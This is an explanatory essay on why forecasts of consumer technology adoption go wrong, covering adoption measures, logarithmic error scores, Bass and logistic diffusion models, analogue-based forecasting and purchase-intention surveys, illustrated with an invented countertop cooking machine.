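# Why forecasts of consumer technology adoption go wrong, and what this means for forecasts of AI use

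## What an adoption forecast says and how its error is measured

A technology adoption forecast is an estimate of how many people or households will buy or use a product by some future date. Manufacturers use these estimates to decide how much to produce, network operators to decide what to build, and investors to decide what a company is worth. Some forecasts have been wrong by a factor of more than 100. Forecasters expected the videophone to reach millions of users, but it reached only hundreds. They also expected the mobile phone to reach under a million Americans, but it reached more than a hundred million.

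Forecasters overestimate how far some technologies will spread and underestimate others. In a short essay, *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko largely accepts the popular complaint that forecasters promise too much: nobody commutes by helicopter or lives in an underwater city. But railways, cars, computers and wireless telephones all spread further than people expected, and a successful technology sometimes surprises even its inventor. Any account of forecasting error has to cover both, and it has to start with what the forecaster was counting.

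### Counting adopters

Take an invented product, a countertop machine that cooks a meal from raw ingredients, and an invented country with 100 million adults in 50 million households. Some years after the launch, the facts are these:

| Measure | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness: adults who have heard of the machine | 80 million | 80% of adults |
| Trial: adults who have used one at least once | 30 million | 30% of adults |
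| Ownership: households that have one | 10 million | 20% of households |
| Regular use: adults who use one every week | 8 million | 8% of adults |
| Daily use: adults who use one every day | 2 million | 2% of adults |
| Intensity: meals the machines cook | 40 million a week | about 2% of all meals |

The maker of a machine can report that 30% of adults have adopted it while a journalist reports that 2% use it daily, and both can be correct because adoption and daily use are different measures. Sales figures can also overstate ownership, because some buyers are replacing a broken machine. If the maker has sold 14 million machines but only 10 million households own one, counting each sale as a household overstates ownership by 40%.

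For most of the forecasts in dispute, adoption means the first purchase or first use of a technology by a person or household. Awareness alone does not count. The 30% and the 20% in the table both measure adoption, so each needs its label. Penetration is the share of a stated population that owns or uses the technology at a stated date, and diffusion is the rise of that share over time. None of these terms covers intensity of use, which is how much adopters use the technology.

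Economists have long measured diffusion as the number of adopters divided by a fixed number of potential adopters. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *Technology Diffusion*, point out that this measure counts a company as one adopter whether one worker uses the technology or all of them do. They account for this by multiplying the share of adopters by the average use per adopter. Card transactions per person, for example, equal the share of people who hold a card times the average number of transactions per cardholder. For the cooking machine, 8% of adults times five meals a week per user gives 0.4 machine-cooked meals per adult per week, a figure that could double without any new users.

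Real statistics vary just as widely. Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that in late 2025, 18% of American firms had adopted AI, 41% of workers used generative AI for work, 12% of workers did so daily, and 78% of the labour force worked at a firm that had adopted AI. The wording of a question can also reverse a ranking. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), surveys of workers put the United States ahead of Europe, while surveys of firms put Europe ahead, apparently because the European survey asked firms about a broader set of uses.

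### The parts of a forecast

Suppose a forecaster predicts that 10 million households will own the cooking machine at the end of 2035. That number combines three judgements. The eligible population might be 40 million households, since the other 10 million have no room for the machine. The ceiling, the highest penetration the product will ever reach, might be half of those eligible households. Ownership might be halfway to the ceiling by the end of 2035. Multiplying 40 million by one half and by one half again gives 10 million.

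The forecast also assumes a price and a product. The machine might appeal to a twentieth of eligible households at $2,000 and to most of them at $200. A forecaster who assumed $2,000 and saw the price fall to $200 may have correctly estimated how many households would buy at each price but misjudged how cheaply the machine could be made. The final count of owners doesn't show which kind of mistake was made, so a forecast is much more useful afterwards if it states its assumptions.

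Many forecasters don't specify what they are counting. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, looked for old forecasts to score and found that much of the material was too vague to score. One example in Muehlhauser (2019), *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, is a 1964 forecast of a central data store with "wide access" at some point between 1971 and 1991. The date when this came true differs by decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands of people or billions. By contrast, a 1987 forecast that 52.0% of women aged 15 to 64 in Germany would be registered as employed in 1990 can be checked against the employment register, because it specifies a population, a measure, a date and a level. Forecasters also rarely attach a probability, so readers can't tell a firm expectation from a guess.

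The speed of adoption usually enters through an S-curve. Growth starts slowly, because few people know the product or have seen it work. It then accelerates, as adopters pass on what they know, or as a falling price brings in people for whom the product was not worth it before. It slows again when most of those who will ever want the product already have it. The commonest version is the logistic curve:

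$$\text{penetration at time } t = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-(a + bt)}}$$

Here *K* is the ceiling, *b* sets the speed, and *a* shifts the curve earlier or later. Growth is fastest when penetration reaches half the ceiling. The Bass model of first purchases, in which some people adopt independently and others follow earlier adopters, produces a similar curve.

Comin and Mestieri report that S-curves fit the traditional count of adopters well, but fit measures that include intensity of use much less well. In 53% of 3,921 pairings of a technology with a country, the logistic curve described the data poorly, most often because the ceiling kept rising. The share of households with a television cannot exceed 100%, but the number of televisions per person has no such limit. A forecaster therefore has a weak basis for applying an S-curve from a count of owners to hours of use or units per head.

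### Measuring the size of a miss

The error ratio is the forecast value divided by the actual value. If the forecast was 10 million households and 1 million bought, the ratio is 10, a tenfold overforecast. If the forecast was 10 million and 100 million bought, the ratio is 0.1, a tenfold underforecast. Both forecasts were off by the same factor, but 10 and 0.1 don't look like equal errors, and their average of 5.05 wrongly suggests a strong tendency to overforecast.

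Taking the logarithm fixes this. In base 10, the tenfold overforecast becomes +1 and the tenfold underforecast becomes −1. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a hundredfold miss scores +2 or −2. The average of +1 and −1 is 0, which indicates no overall bias toward overforecasting or underforecasting.

With the more familiar percentage error, an overforecast can be wrong by 900% or 9,000%, but an underforecast of a quantity that can't fall below zero is never wrong by more than 100%. Tofallis (2021), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection and model estimation*, shows that choosing between forecasting methods by their average percentage error therefore systematically favours those that predict too little. Suppose sales will turn out to be either 1 million or 100 million, with equal chances. A forecast of 1 million is off by 0% or 99%, about 50% on average. A forecast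 of 10 million is within a factor of ten of both outcomes, but it is off by 900% or 90%, which averages 495%, about ten times as much. Squaring the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of forecast to outcome reverses the ranking, since 10 million then has an average error of 1 and 1 million has an average error of 2. Tofallis proves the general result that fitting by squared log ratios aims at the geometric mean, which here is 10 million.

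Logarithms also turn the multiplied parts of a forecast into a sum. Suppose a forecaster got the eligible population right, put the ceiling at 50% when it was 25%, and expected ownership to be halfway to the ceiling when it was a tenth of the way. The error ratios of the parts are 1, 2 and 5, and the total is 10. In base-10 logarithms, these become 0, 0.3 and 0.7, which add up to 1, so most of the error came from overestimating the speed of adoption. Errors can also cancel. If a forecast puts the ceiling at twice its true value and progress toward it at half, the total error is zero even though both parts were wrong.

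The measure can't be calculated when nobody bought the product, because that would mean dividing by zero. Some researchers add one to both values first, as in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), where the actual count was zero in 209 of 608 cases. For product sales, the score then depends on the unit. A forecast of 1 million households against sales of zero scores 6 if the unit is one household and 0.3 if it is a million households. The measure also limits how large an error can be when a high forecast proves too low, since actual penetration can be at most twice a forecast of 50%. Finally, it leaves out the financial consequences of an error. A company that builds ten times too many factories may go bankrupt, while one that builds a tenth of what it needed only loses sales.

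### Never, late, or through another product

An error ratio measures how far off a forecast was on one date. Suppose again that the forecast was 10 million households by the end of 2035, but only 100,000 own the machine on that date. The ratio is 100, and at least three different histories of adoption could produce it.

In the first history, ownership never rises much above 100,000 and is still at that level in 2065. This is an error of level. In the second, ownership reaches 10 million in 2055. This is an error of timing, because the forecaster was right about the demand but twenty years early. In the third, ownership of the machine stays at 100,000, but by 2035 about 12 million households have an ordinary oven with software that does the same job. This is an error of form, because people wanted what the forecaster expected but got it through another product. The ratio of forecast to actual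 adoption is 100 for the machine and about 0.8 for automatic cooking at home.

Nobody can tell a level error from a timing error by looking at sales on the due date. In *Not even wrong*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans suggests asking what would have to change for the product to work. The Bell Rocket Belt, a jet pack, flew for 21 seconds because it burned almost a litre of fuel per second, and a half-hour flight would have needed nearly two tonnes. Engineers knew in 1962 that no foreseeable development could fix that. Apple's Newton, a pocket computer of the 1990s, was just too early, since chips were getting cheaper and better at a known pace. The test works well for engineering but, as Evans concedes, is weaker on whether people will want the result.

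The error caused by a delay in adoption also depends on when the forecast is checked. Suppose a forecast follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 20 million households, a speed of 0.5 per year and a midpoint in 2035, and actual ownership follows the same curve five years late. In 2030 the forecast is 1.5 million households and the actual figure is about 130,000, an error ratio of 11. By 2045 the forecast is 19.9 million and the actual figure is 18.5 million, so the ratio has fallen to 1.07.

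Forecast dates don't seem to be consistently too early or too late. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that forecasts overestimated the time an event would take as often as they underestimated it, and *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) found the same for horizons of ten years or more. But both results are based on the gap between the forecast date and the actual date, so they exclude the most overoptimistic forecasts, those of events that never happened.

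Errors of form often involve the older product too. According to Odlyzko's essay, the number of horses in Britain did not peak until 1905, although supporters and opponents of the railway alike had expected it to do away with the horse. The railway carried ever more goods and passengers, and horses had to bring them to the station. Odlyzko adds that communication and travel have grown together, although people have expected them to replace each other for two centuries. A forecaster who sets a new product's ceiling by assuming that everyone who uses the old one will switch is likely to set it too high.

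### Why lists of bad predictions mislead

Popular collections of failed forecasts can't show how often forecasts fail, because their compilers chose only forecasts that failed. Scientific American's *Use It Better*, for example, lists the worst technology predictions of all time, and reading enough of them leaves the impression that experts are nearly always wrong.

*Failures in technology forecasting*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, examines four cases that the philosopher Toby Ord and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had used as warnings against trusting experts who call a technology impossible or remote. It argues that people who look for four striking failures will find them almost as surely if experts are right 99% of the time as if they are right 1% of the time. Among 10,000 forecasts, there would be 100 failures to pick from at 99% accuracy and 9,900 at 1% accuracy. If four forecasts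 were instead drawn at random, the probability that all four had failed would be one in a hundred million at 99% accuracy and 96% at 1% accuracy.

One reader of the essay objected that hand-picked cases are still evidence when the pool is small. If there have been only about a hundred really important technologies, and two of them surprised almost everyone, then the rate of such surprises is at least 2%. That is correct, but it gives only a minimum. Lists of visionaries who were proved right have a similar defect, because they pick out successful forecasts instead of failed ones.

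Fixing the list of forecasts before looking at the outcomes avoids this problem. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by 2000. A later panel of eight experts judged about 45% of them accurate, whereas Kahn and Wiener appear to have expected 90 to 95% (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*). Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that less than half of the American predictions from those years had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions that nothing would change were no more or less accurate than predictions of change. Mullins took forecasts from whole documents and counted one as correct if the error in its predicted date was within 30% of the forecast horizon, so a ten-year forecast could be off by three years.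 Of 128 technology forecasts, 47 met this standard.

These rates were calculated under different rules, and they mostly measure whether something happened rather than how many people took it up. Under the rules Mullins used, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 counts as correct, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then does not. One of the best-rated items on Kahn and Wiener's list was "pervasive business use of computers". The item did not specify a number of businesses, so a forecaster who expected businesses to buy a tenth as many computers as they did would have received the same rating.

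## Projecting a growth curve from early sales or from similar products

Forecasters often fit a growth curve, usually the logistic curve or the Bass model, to a product's first few years of sales and extend it. Before launch, they borrow the curve of an older product. Both models describe past products well once adoption is nearly complete, but they work much less well while it is under way, when a forecast would be useful.

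### The logistic and Bass equations

The logistic curve follows from a simple rule about growth. If *S* is the number of adopters, *K* the ceiling and *b* the speed, then:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = b\,S\left(1 - \frac{S}{K}\right)$$

When *S* is much smaller than *K*, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As *S* approaches *K*, the bracket shrinks toward zero and growth slows to a stop. But this rule can't explain a product's first buyers, because growth is zero when *S* is zero.

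The marketing scholar Frank Bass solved this by adding people who buy regardless of what others do. In the model that Bass (1969) published in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, *F*(*t*) is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time *t*, and *f*(*t*) is the rate at which that share is rising:

$$\frac{f(t)}{1 - F(t)} = p + qF(t)$$

The left side is the hazard, the fraction adopting per year among people who will eventually adopt but haven't yet. The coefficient of innovation, *p*, is the part of the hazard that is present from launch. The coefficient of imitation, *q*, sets how much the hazard rises as others adopt. With *p* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.38, the yearly adoption rate among the remaining people is 3% at launch, 22% once half have adopted, and almost 41% near the end. If *p* is zero, the equation reduces to the logistic rule.

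Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, give the solution for a product that starts with no adopters:

$$F(t) = \frac{p\,(1 - u)}{p + q\,u}, \qquad u = e^{-(p+q)t}$$

Multiplying *F*(*t*) by the market size *m*, the number of people or households that will ever adopt, gives the number of adopters at time *t*. First purchases per year rise and then fall, with a peak at:

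$$t^* = \frac{\ln(q/p)}{p+q}$$

If *q* is smaller than *p*, there is no later peak and first purchases decline from the launch onward.

The textbook notes *Product Adoption and Diffusion* put the average published values between 0.0007 and 0.03 for *p* and between 0.38 and 0.53 for *q*. Take the invented cooking machine again, in its country of 50 million households, and suppose that 20 million of them will eventually buy one. With *q* at 0.38, two values of *p* give these results:

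| | *p* = 0.03 | *p* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak of first purchases | 6.2 years | 9.3 years |
| Adopted by year 3 | 15.1% (3.0 million) | 5.4% (1.1 million) |
| Adopted by year 5 | 33.1% (6.6 million) | 13.4% (2.7 million) |
| Adopted by year 10 | 81.3% (16.3 million) | 55.4% (11.1 million) |

For year 5 with *p* = 0.03, *u* is 0.129, so *F* is (0.03 × 0.871) / (0.03 + 0.38 × 0.129), or 0.331. The percentages are shares of eventual adopters. As shares of all households, the year 5 figures are 13% in the first column and 5% in the second. A forecaster who assumed 0.03 when the true value was 0.01 would overestimate adoption by a factor of 2.8 in year 3 and 1.5 in year 10.

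The name "coefficient of imitation" is a little misleading, because a high *q* doesn't necessarily show that people are copying each other. The coefficient captures anything that speeds up adoption as the number of owners grows. Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics*, note that more adopters can also attract more complementary products, such as smartphone apps, and more support services. Rapidly falling prices may raise *q* too, and the basic equation has no term for price. Langrené and colleagues describe a 1994 extension that multiplies the hazard by a function of price changes, but a forecaster who uses it must also forecast the price.

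### Why early sales don't settle the curve

Bass's original way of estimating the three parameters shows the difficulty. It relates next year's first purchases to *S*, the number of adopters so far:

$$\text{first purchases next year} = pm + (q-p)\,S - \frac{q}{m}\,S^2$$

The first two terms govern early growth. Many different ceilings are compatible with the same values of *pm* and *q* − *p*, and only the last term distinguishes them. That term is tiny while *S* is small compared with *m*. Suppose the cooking machine has *pm* = 0.2 million and *q* − *p* = 0.37, and consider three possible ceilings:

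| Adopters (millions) | Ceiling 10 million | Ceiling 20 million | Ceiling 40 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| Year 5 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Year 10 | 7.4 | 11.1 | 14.6 |
| Year 15 | 9.6 | 18.0 | 31.9 |

The totals differ by about 3% after three years, well within the error of most sales data, but after fifteen years the highest is more than three times the lowest.

With perfectly accurate data, a forecaster could in principle work out which of these curves was right, but only if they knew the exact form of the curve. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a family of S-curves in which growth is purely exponential until the curve reaches half its ceiling. No amount of data from before that point, however precise, is enough to determine the ceiling. Real adoption may well be like this. Early sales come from enthusiasts,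 and if the majority decides on different grounds, those sales don't indicate how many others will buy.

*Problems in Predicting New Product Growth for Consumer Durables* (Heeler and Hustad, 1980) applied the Bass model to data from several countries. The estimates were unstable when there was little data, and they systematically understated the time to peak sales. Goodwin and colleagues cite the paper for the rule of thumb that the model needs at least five sales figures.

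An earlier method of estimating growth curves made the estimates look far more certain than they were, because it counted only sampling error and left out other sources of error, such as marketing that the model ignored. Srinivasan and Mason (1986), in *Nonlinear Least Squares Estimation of New Product Diffusion Models*, instead chose the curve that minimised the squared gaps between model and data, with an error term that covered the other sources too. This gave valid standard errors, so forecasters could see how uncertain the estimates were. It did not reduce that uncertainty, and the predictions were only about as good as before.

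*Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) compares several models of home solar adoption on quarters not used to fit them. The Bass model missed by 47% on average, compared with 16% for the best model, which represents each household's decision to buy now or wait. The study attributes the Bass model's poor result to the early stage of adoption, before the data had taken on an S-shape. The fitted values of *p* and *q* would put the sales peak about 24 years after the start of the series.

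*Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history* (Vartanova, Selling and colleagues, 2026) describes the Bass model as needing a data series long enough to identify it, so waiting for sales to peak would help. But *Product Adoption and Diffusion* gives an average time to peak of 16 years in developed countries, and by then most of the decisions that needed a forecast have been made.

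Even then, the peak may not be final. According to the textbook notes *Market Entry and Diffusion*, Golder and Tellis found in 2004 that sales of consumer durables typically grow by 45% a year for eight years, then drop by 15% and stay below the earlier peak for five years. The drop usually comes when the product has reached 35 to 50% of its market. In the Bass model, first purchases also peak a little before half of eventual adopters have bought. A forecaster therefore can't easily tell during a slump whether sales have peaked for good or will surge again, as they did for mobile phones.

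### Why fitted ceilings are often too low

Fitting software tends to estimate a ceiling that is too low, even though the three ceilings in the table fit the early data about equally well. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, observed that the estimated ceiling is often close to the number of adopters in the last year of data. When another year of growth is added, the estimated ceiling rises.

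They first re-estimated the Bass model for twelve innovations, adding later observations step by step. On average, when observed penetration rose by 10%, the estimate of *m* rose by about 5%, that of *q* fell by 10% and that of *p* rose by 15%. To test whether this happened only because the Bass model was wrong for those products, they also fitted it to artificial data generated from a Bass curve with added noise. The estimates drifted by about the same amounts, even though the model was correct for these data. Under conditions typical of marketing data, the fit could underestimate *m* by 20% and overestimate *q* by 30%. The bias depended on the amount of noise, the number of data points and how far adoption was from its ceiling.

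In the cooking machine example, lowering the ceiling from 20 to 10 million reduces the fifth-year total by 7%. Raising it from 20 to 40 million adds only 4%, and doubling it again adds another 2%. The closer the ceiling is to the data, the more it bends the curve within the years already observed. When software fits the curve to every bump in the sales figures, a low ceiling can therefore improve the fit more than a high one. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, describes the same tendency in logistic fits, which flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows.

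When Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic, the estimated turning point stayed close to the date of the forecast until the real turning point arrived, so at almost every stage before then the curve implied that growth was about to slow. They see the same pattern in predictions of peak oil. The geologist M. King Hubbert forecast in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and later forecasters kept predicting that a peak was imminent while production continued to rise.

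Estimated ceilings may rise because of fitting error, but also because the true ceiling is rising, as when the population grows or falling prices bring in new buyers. Van den Bulte and Lilien tried to allow for this by adding free parameters to the model for six innovations, but the estimates then drifted more. Estimates can also drift downward. Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found that the direction depends on the skew of the adoption curve, that is, on whether its rise or its decline is more drawn out.

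*Forecasting* advises choosing the fit with the highest ceiling, usually one that gives more weight to recent data. This would offset the bias for a product that is still spreading, but it would make the forecast worse for a product whose sales have stalled. The review also reports that researchers disagree about estimates of the ceiling made before the midpoint. Some trust none of them, while others have calculated how uncertain they are for a given amount of data and noise. Langrené and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which a search procedure modelled on natural selection gave unbiased estimates from pre-peak data. A better search can find the best-fitting curve more reliably, but it can't help much if ceilings of 10 million and 40 million fit almost equally well.

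### Borrowing a curve from similar products

A company can forecast a product's sales before launch by fitting the Bass model to an older product and reusing that product's *p* and *q*. It usually estimates *m* separately, from sources such as a survey of purchase intentions, population data or managers' judgement, because two products can spread at the same pace but end up with very different numbers of buyers.

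The older product is called an analogue, and managers often choose it. Goodwin and colleagues describe how Bass and co-workers asked managers whether satellite television subscriptions from 1994 to 1999 would develop more like colour television sales in the 1960s or cable subscriptions in the 1980s. They chose cable, and the results were promising, but only five observations were available to test them. Managers may also choose an analogue because it is recent, easy to remember or superficially similar. Other researchers have tried scoring candidates on the economic situation, buyers' behaviour and marketing strategy, or using software to find the closest match.

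Goodwin and colleagues ran a much larger test, using American sales data for 97 consumer electronics products. They took 23 products launched before 1995 as analogues and forecast the annual sales of 21 later ones, including digital cameras, MP3 players and smartphones, with 210 yearly observations in all. They measured the average error as a percentage of each product's average annual sales:

| Source of *p* and *q* | Average error |
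|---|---|
| The product's own sales, fitted afterwards | 13.7% |
| The best single analogue, known only afterwards | 30.1% |
| Average of all 23 analogues | 53.3% |
| Average of the five most similar analogues | 53.4% |
| Regression on product attributes | 53.8% |
| The single most similar analogue | 64.9% |
| One analogue picked at random | 69.3% |
| Published averages for consumer electronics | 69.0% and 103.1% |

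The researchers compared products on 13 attributes, such as portability and the number of days an average earner had to work to afford one, but forecasts based on the most similar product were not significantly better than forecasts based on a random one. Averaging over several analogues did help, though using more than five or six added little. The best methods had errors of about 50%, close to the 49% that a 1967 study found in 16 firms' forecasts of new consumer products.

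These figures also make the method look more accurate than it is. Goodwin and colleagues took each product's market ceiling from its later sales, so the forecasts missed by 50% even with the ceiling known. Some of the remaining error came from changes over time. Products launched after 1995 had higher values of *q* than older ones, and the regression set *q* too low by 0.26 on average. With *p* at 0.03, raising *q* from 0.38 to 0.64 would move the sales peak from 6.2 years after launch to 4.6. Forecasters could use more recent analogues, but those have short sales histories, which also distort the estimates of *p* and *q*.

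A more serious problem is that failed products leave little data. Vartanova and colleagues list this among the recurring weaknesses of forecasting from analogues, which they avoid by predicting ownership from ratings of a product's attributes. In the 2013 test, Goodwin and colleagues left out products with no recorded sales and rejected potential analogues that had fewer than five sales figures or gave implausible Bass parameters. They had good statistical reasons, since two years of sales are too few to fit a curve. But this meant that a product withdrawn after two years could not inform forecasts for later products.

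Suppose that companies once launched ten machines similar to the cooking machine. Three reached 30% of households, and the other seven disappeared after reaching 1%. The average for all ten is 9.7%, but a forecaster whose database contains only the three successes will expect 30%, about three times as much. The forecaster can avoid this error by taking *m* from a survey, but the borrowed *p* and *q* still come only from products that succeeded. *F*(*t*) in the Bass model always rises to 100% of *m*, so the model can represent a failure only through a very small *m*. The forecaster can't learn from the successful products that *m* might be so small.

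### Search traffic and machine learning

Recent methods combine the sales of similar products with other information. *Analogy-based life cycle forecasts with pre-release buzz* (Schaer, Kourentzes and Fildes, 2026) estimates a video game's total market from the number of Google searches for it before release, and combines this estimate with the sales pattern of earlier games in the series. Searches were informative up to 18 weeks before release and made forecasts of lifetime sales up to 21% more accurate. If this means that the error shrank by 21%, a forecast that would have been off by 50% would, at best, be off by about 40%.

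Schaer said in an interview with the Drexel News Blog (*How a New Model Effectively Predicts New Product Sales Prior to Launch*, 2026) that advertising spending had very little predictive value by comparison. The model consistently underestimated demand, and Schaer suggested combining it with expert forecasts, which tend to be too high. Schaer expects the method to suit products that come in generations, such as smartphones and cameras. The first smart glasses had no known audience, unlike a game in an established series. For products without a predecessor, the researchers suggest averaging over a publisher's other series, a method that still beat simple baselines.

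In *Cold-Start Forecasting of New Product Life-Cycles via Conditional Diffusion Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a machine-learning model on a product's characteristics, the sales histories of similar products, and the product's own early sales, if any. The model generates many possible sales curves rather than one. On weekly sales of 86 Intel processors, its average error was about 15% lower than the best rival method's. Compared with the Bass model, its error was 53% lower for forecasts one to eight weeks ahead and 43% lower for nine to sixteen weeks.

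The same researchers tested the model on 12 repositories of open language models, using daily "likes" as a stand-in for adoption. The error was again about 15% lower than the best rival's, and leaving out the similar products raised it by 13%. The forecasts covered at most sixteen weeks for the processors and five days for the repositories, so neither test shows that the method could estimate how many households will own a new kind of product in ten years. Intel's processors also had many close predecessors for the model to learn from.

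An older, simpler addition is the time a product took to get from development to market. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, found that products with a longer delay had a lower *p* and a later sales peak, and that including the delay significantly improved early forecasts. The model in *Will It Ever Fly?* forecasts only when sales will take off. At launch, its expected average error is 1.9 years for recent product categories, which took six years on average to take off. Many of the products took off when their price came near $1,000, $500 or $100, so a forecaster who expects a price to fall past one of these points has some basis for predicting the takeoff date.

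### Several ceilings instead of one line

The Bass model's shape may be sound even when forecasts made with it are wrong. Bass reported that the model predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well when he applied it to historical data on eleven consumer durables. In the test by Goodwin and colleagues, a curve fitted afterwards to smartphone sales from 2003 onward was off by only 2.1%. But nobody could have known the right parameters in 2003, and with *p* and *q* from the best of the 23 analogues, the error was 45.1%.

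That is a reason to keep the model but present its results differently. After five years, when the cooking machine has about 2.7 million owners, a forecaster can't justify a single projection of 18 million for year 15, but can justify a range of 9.6 to 31.9 million if each ceiling comes with a condition. The ceiling might be 10 million if the machine stays at its current price, 20 million if the price halves, and 40 million if every household with room for one buys it.

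The range also shows when the uncertainty should shrink. In year 5, annual first purchases would be 0.8, 0.9 or 1.0 million under the three ceilings, too close to tell apart. In year 8, they would be 1.1, 1.8 or 2.3 million, and the forecaster could probably rule out at least one ceiling.

Bayesian methods base the width of such ranges on evidence instead of on three ceilings that someone picked. *New Models from Old* starts with the spread of Bass parameters across a variety of earlier products and updates it as sales of the new one come in. *Predicting future insurance markets* (2026) uses a Bayesian Bass model to simulate many random adoption paths. But if the earlier products all sold for years, even the lowest path will be a modest success, and the forecaster has to add the possibility of failure separately.

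## Asking consumers, experts and sellers what will happen

A company with no sales to extrapolate can ask people what they would buy. Forecasters who use the Bass model often estimate the market size, *m*, from these answers. Companies, including AT&T with its videophone, have surveyed consumers this way for decades. *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and their Behavior* (Morwitz, 2012) cites a 1989 study by Jamieson and Bass in which 70 to 90% of market research firms' clients said they regularly measured purchase intentions.

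### From a survey answer to a sales forecast

Researchers describe the product and its price to a sample of possible buyers. They ask each person how likely they are to buy it within a stated period, usually offering five answers from "definitely will buy" to "definitely will not buy". Many people who say they will buy do not, so the researchers multiply the number of people who gave each answer by a conversion rate, the share of them expected to buy. They then add up the expected buyers and scale the total up to the whole market.

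Suppose a survey asks 1,000 of the 40 million households with room for the cooking machine whether they will buy one in its first year. The conversion rates here are invented:

| Answer | Households | Conversion rate | Expected buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely will buy | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Probably will buy | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| May or may not buy | 300 | 5% | 15 |
| Probably will not buy | 250 | 2% | 5 |
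| Definitely will not buy | 150 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 100 |

The survey results imply that 4 million of the 40 million households, or 10%, would buy. But the researchers told every respondent about the machine, and no launch reaches everyone. If half of the households hear of it in the first year and 80% of those can find it on sale, the forecast falls to 1.6 million. A forecaster who counted every "definitely" and "probably" as a sale, and assumed that everyone would hear of the machine and find it, would predict 12 million, which is 7.5 times as many. Ignoring the conversion rates multiplies the forecast by 3, and ignoring limited awareness and availability multiplies it by another 2.5.

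Forecasters take conversion rates for a new product from similar products or industry norms, according to Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar (2000), in *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services*. Jamieson and Bass described several sets of norms in use, so two firms could turn the same answers into different forecasts. According to the marketing publication MarketingProfs, ACNielsen's BASES, a popular commercial model, adjusts stated intentions using what earlier respondents went on to buy. Like borrowed growth curves, such data leave out many failures, because ideas that companies drop after a bad test never reach the shops.

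Without norms, analysts sometimes assign the answers evenly spaced probabilities of 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%. In the example, that would produce a forecast that 47% of households will buy. *Do Survey Response Scales Accurately Measure Customer Intentions?* (Brownback, 2026) describes two surveys of about 1,200 Americans each that asked people to put percentages on such answers. Respondents gave "likely" answers lower probabilities than even spacing implies, and "unlikely" answers higher ones. Part of the gap between intention and behaviour may therefore come from analysts misinterpreting the answers.

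### When people buy more than they said they would

The economist Thomas Juster tried to avoid the problem by asking for probabilities directly. In July 1964, US Census Bureau interviewers returned to about 800 households that had just answered an ordinary survey of buying intentions. They asked for the prospects of buying a car, among other things, on a scale from 0 to 10 with odds beside each point, such as "Probable (7 in 10)". Six months later they asked what the households had bought. Juster (1966), in *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability*, gives the car purchases by the answers to the ordinary survey:

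| Intention to buy a car | Households | Bought within six months |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely or probably, within six months | 26 | 13 (50%) |
| Maybe or don't know, within six months | 23 | 8 (35%) |
| Definitely, probably, maybe or don't know, within twelve months | 46 | 14 (30%) |
| No | 300 | 32 (11%) |
| All | 395 | 67 (17%) |

Only half of the 26 households with the firmest plans to buy a car bought one. A forecast that counted all 26 as buyers, and no one else, would still have been far too low, because 67 households bought a car. Nearly half of the purchases came from the 300 households that had said they would not buy, even though few of them did.

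The probability scale identified many of these buyers. Households that gave a probability above zero of buying within two years made 88% of the purchases, while those that had said they would or might buy within a year made 37%. But the scale's six-month forecast was still too low. The average stated probability was 12%, and 17% of households bought, even though strikes had made new cars scarce. An earlier trial in a Detroit suburb was also too low, with a forecast of 17% when 22% bought.

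Sales records can correct an error like this if it stays about the same from year to year. Armstrong and his co-authors used the previous period's gap between intentions and purchases to adjust the next forecast, for car sales in France and the United States and for American wireless telephone subscriptions from 1993 to 1996. Combining several such methods gave errors about a third smaller than extrapolating past sales. A 1997 study by Lee, Elango and Schnaars had found the reverse for cars and houses, and reanalysing both sets of data did not settle the disagreement. Armstrong and his co-authors suspect that the results differed because of the earlier study's survey, which used a three-point scale and did not follow up respondents. The correction cannot be used before a product's launch because it requires past sales.

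### Why the gap is wider for new products

*Stated intentions and purchase behavior* (Sun and Morwitz, 2010) gives three reasons why purchases differ from stated intentions. People misreport what they intend, and they often exaggerate their demand for new high-tech products. Their circumstances or the product's price may change after the survey. And people who sincerely intend to buy and don't change their minds may still not buy, for example because the product is out of stock.

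Being surveyed can also make people more likely to buy, especially if they have little experience with the product. Conversion rates measured on survey respondents may therefore be too high for everyone else.

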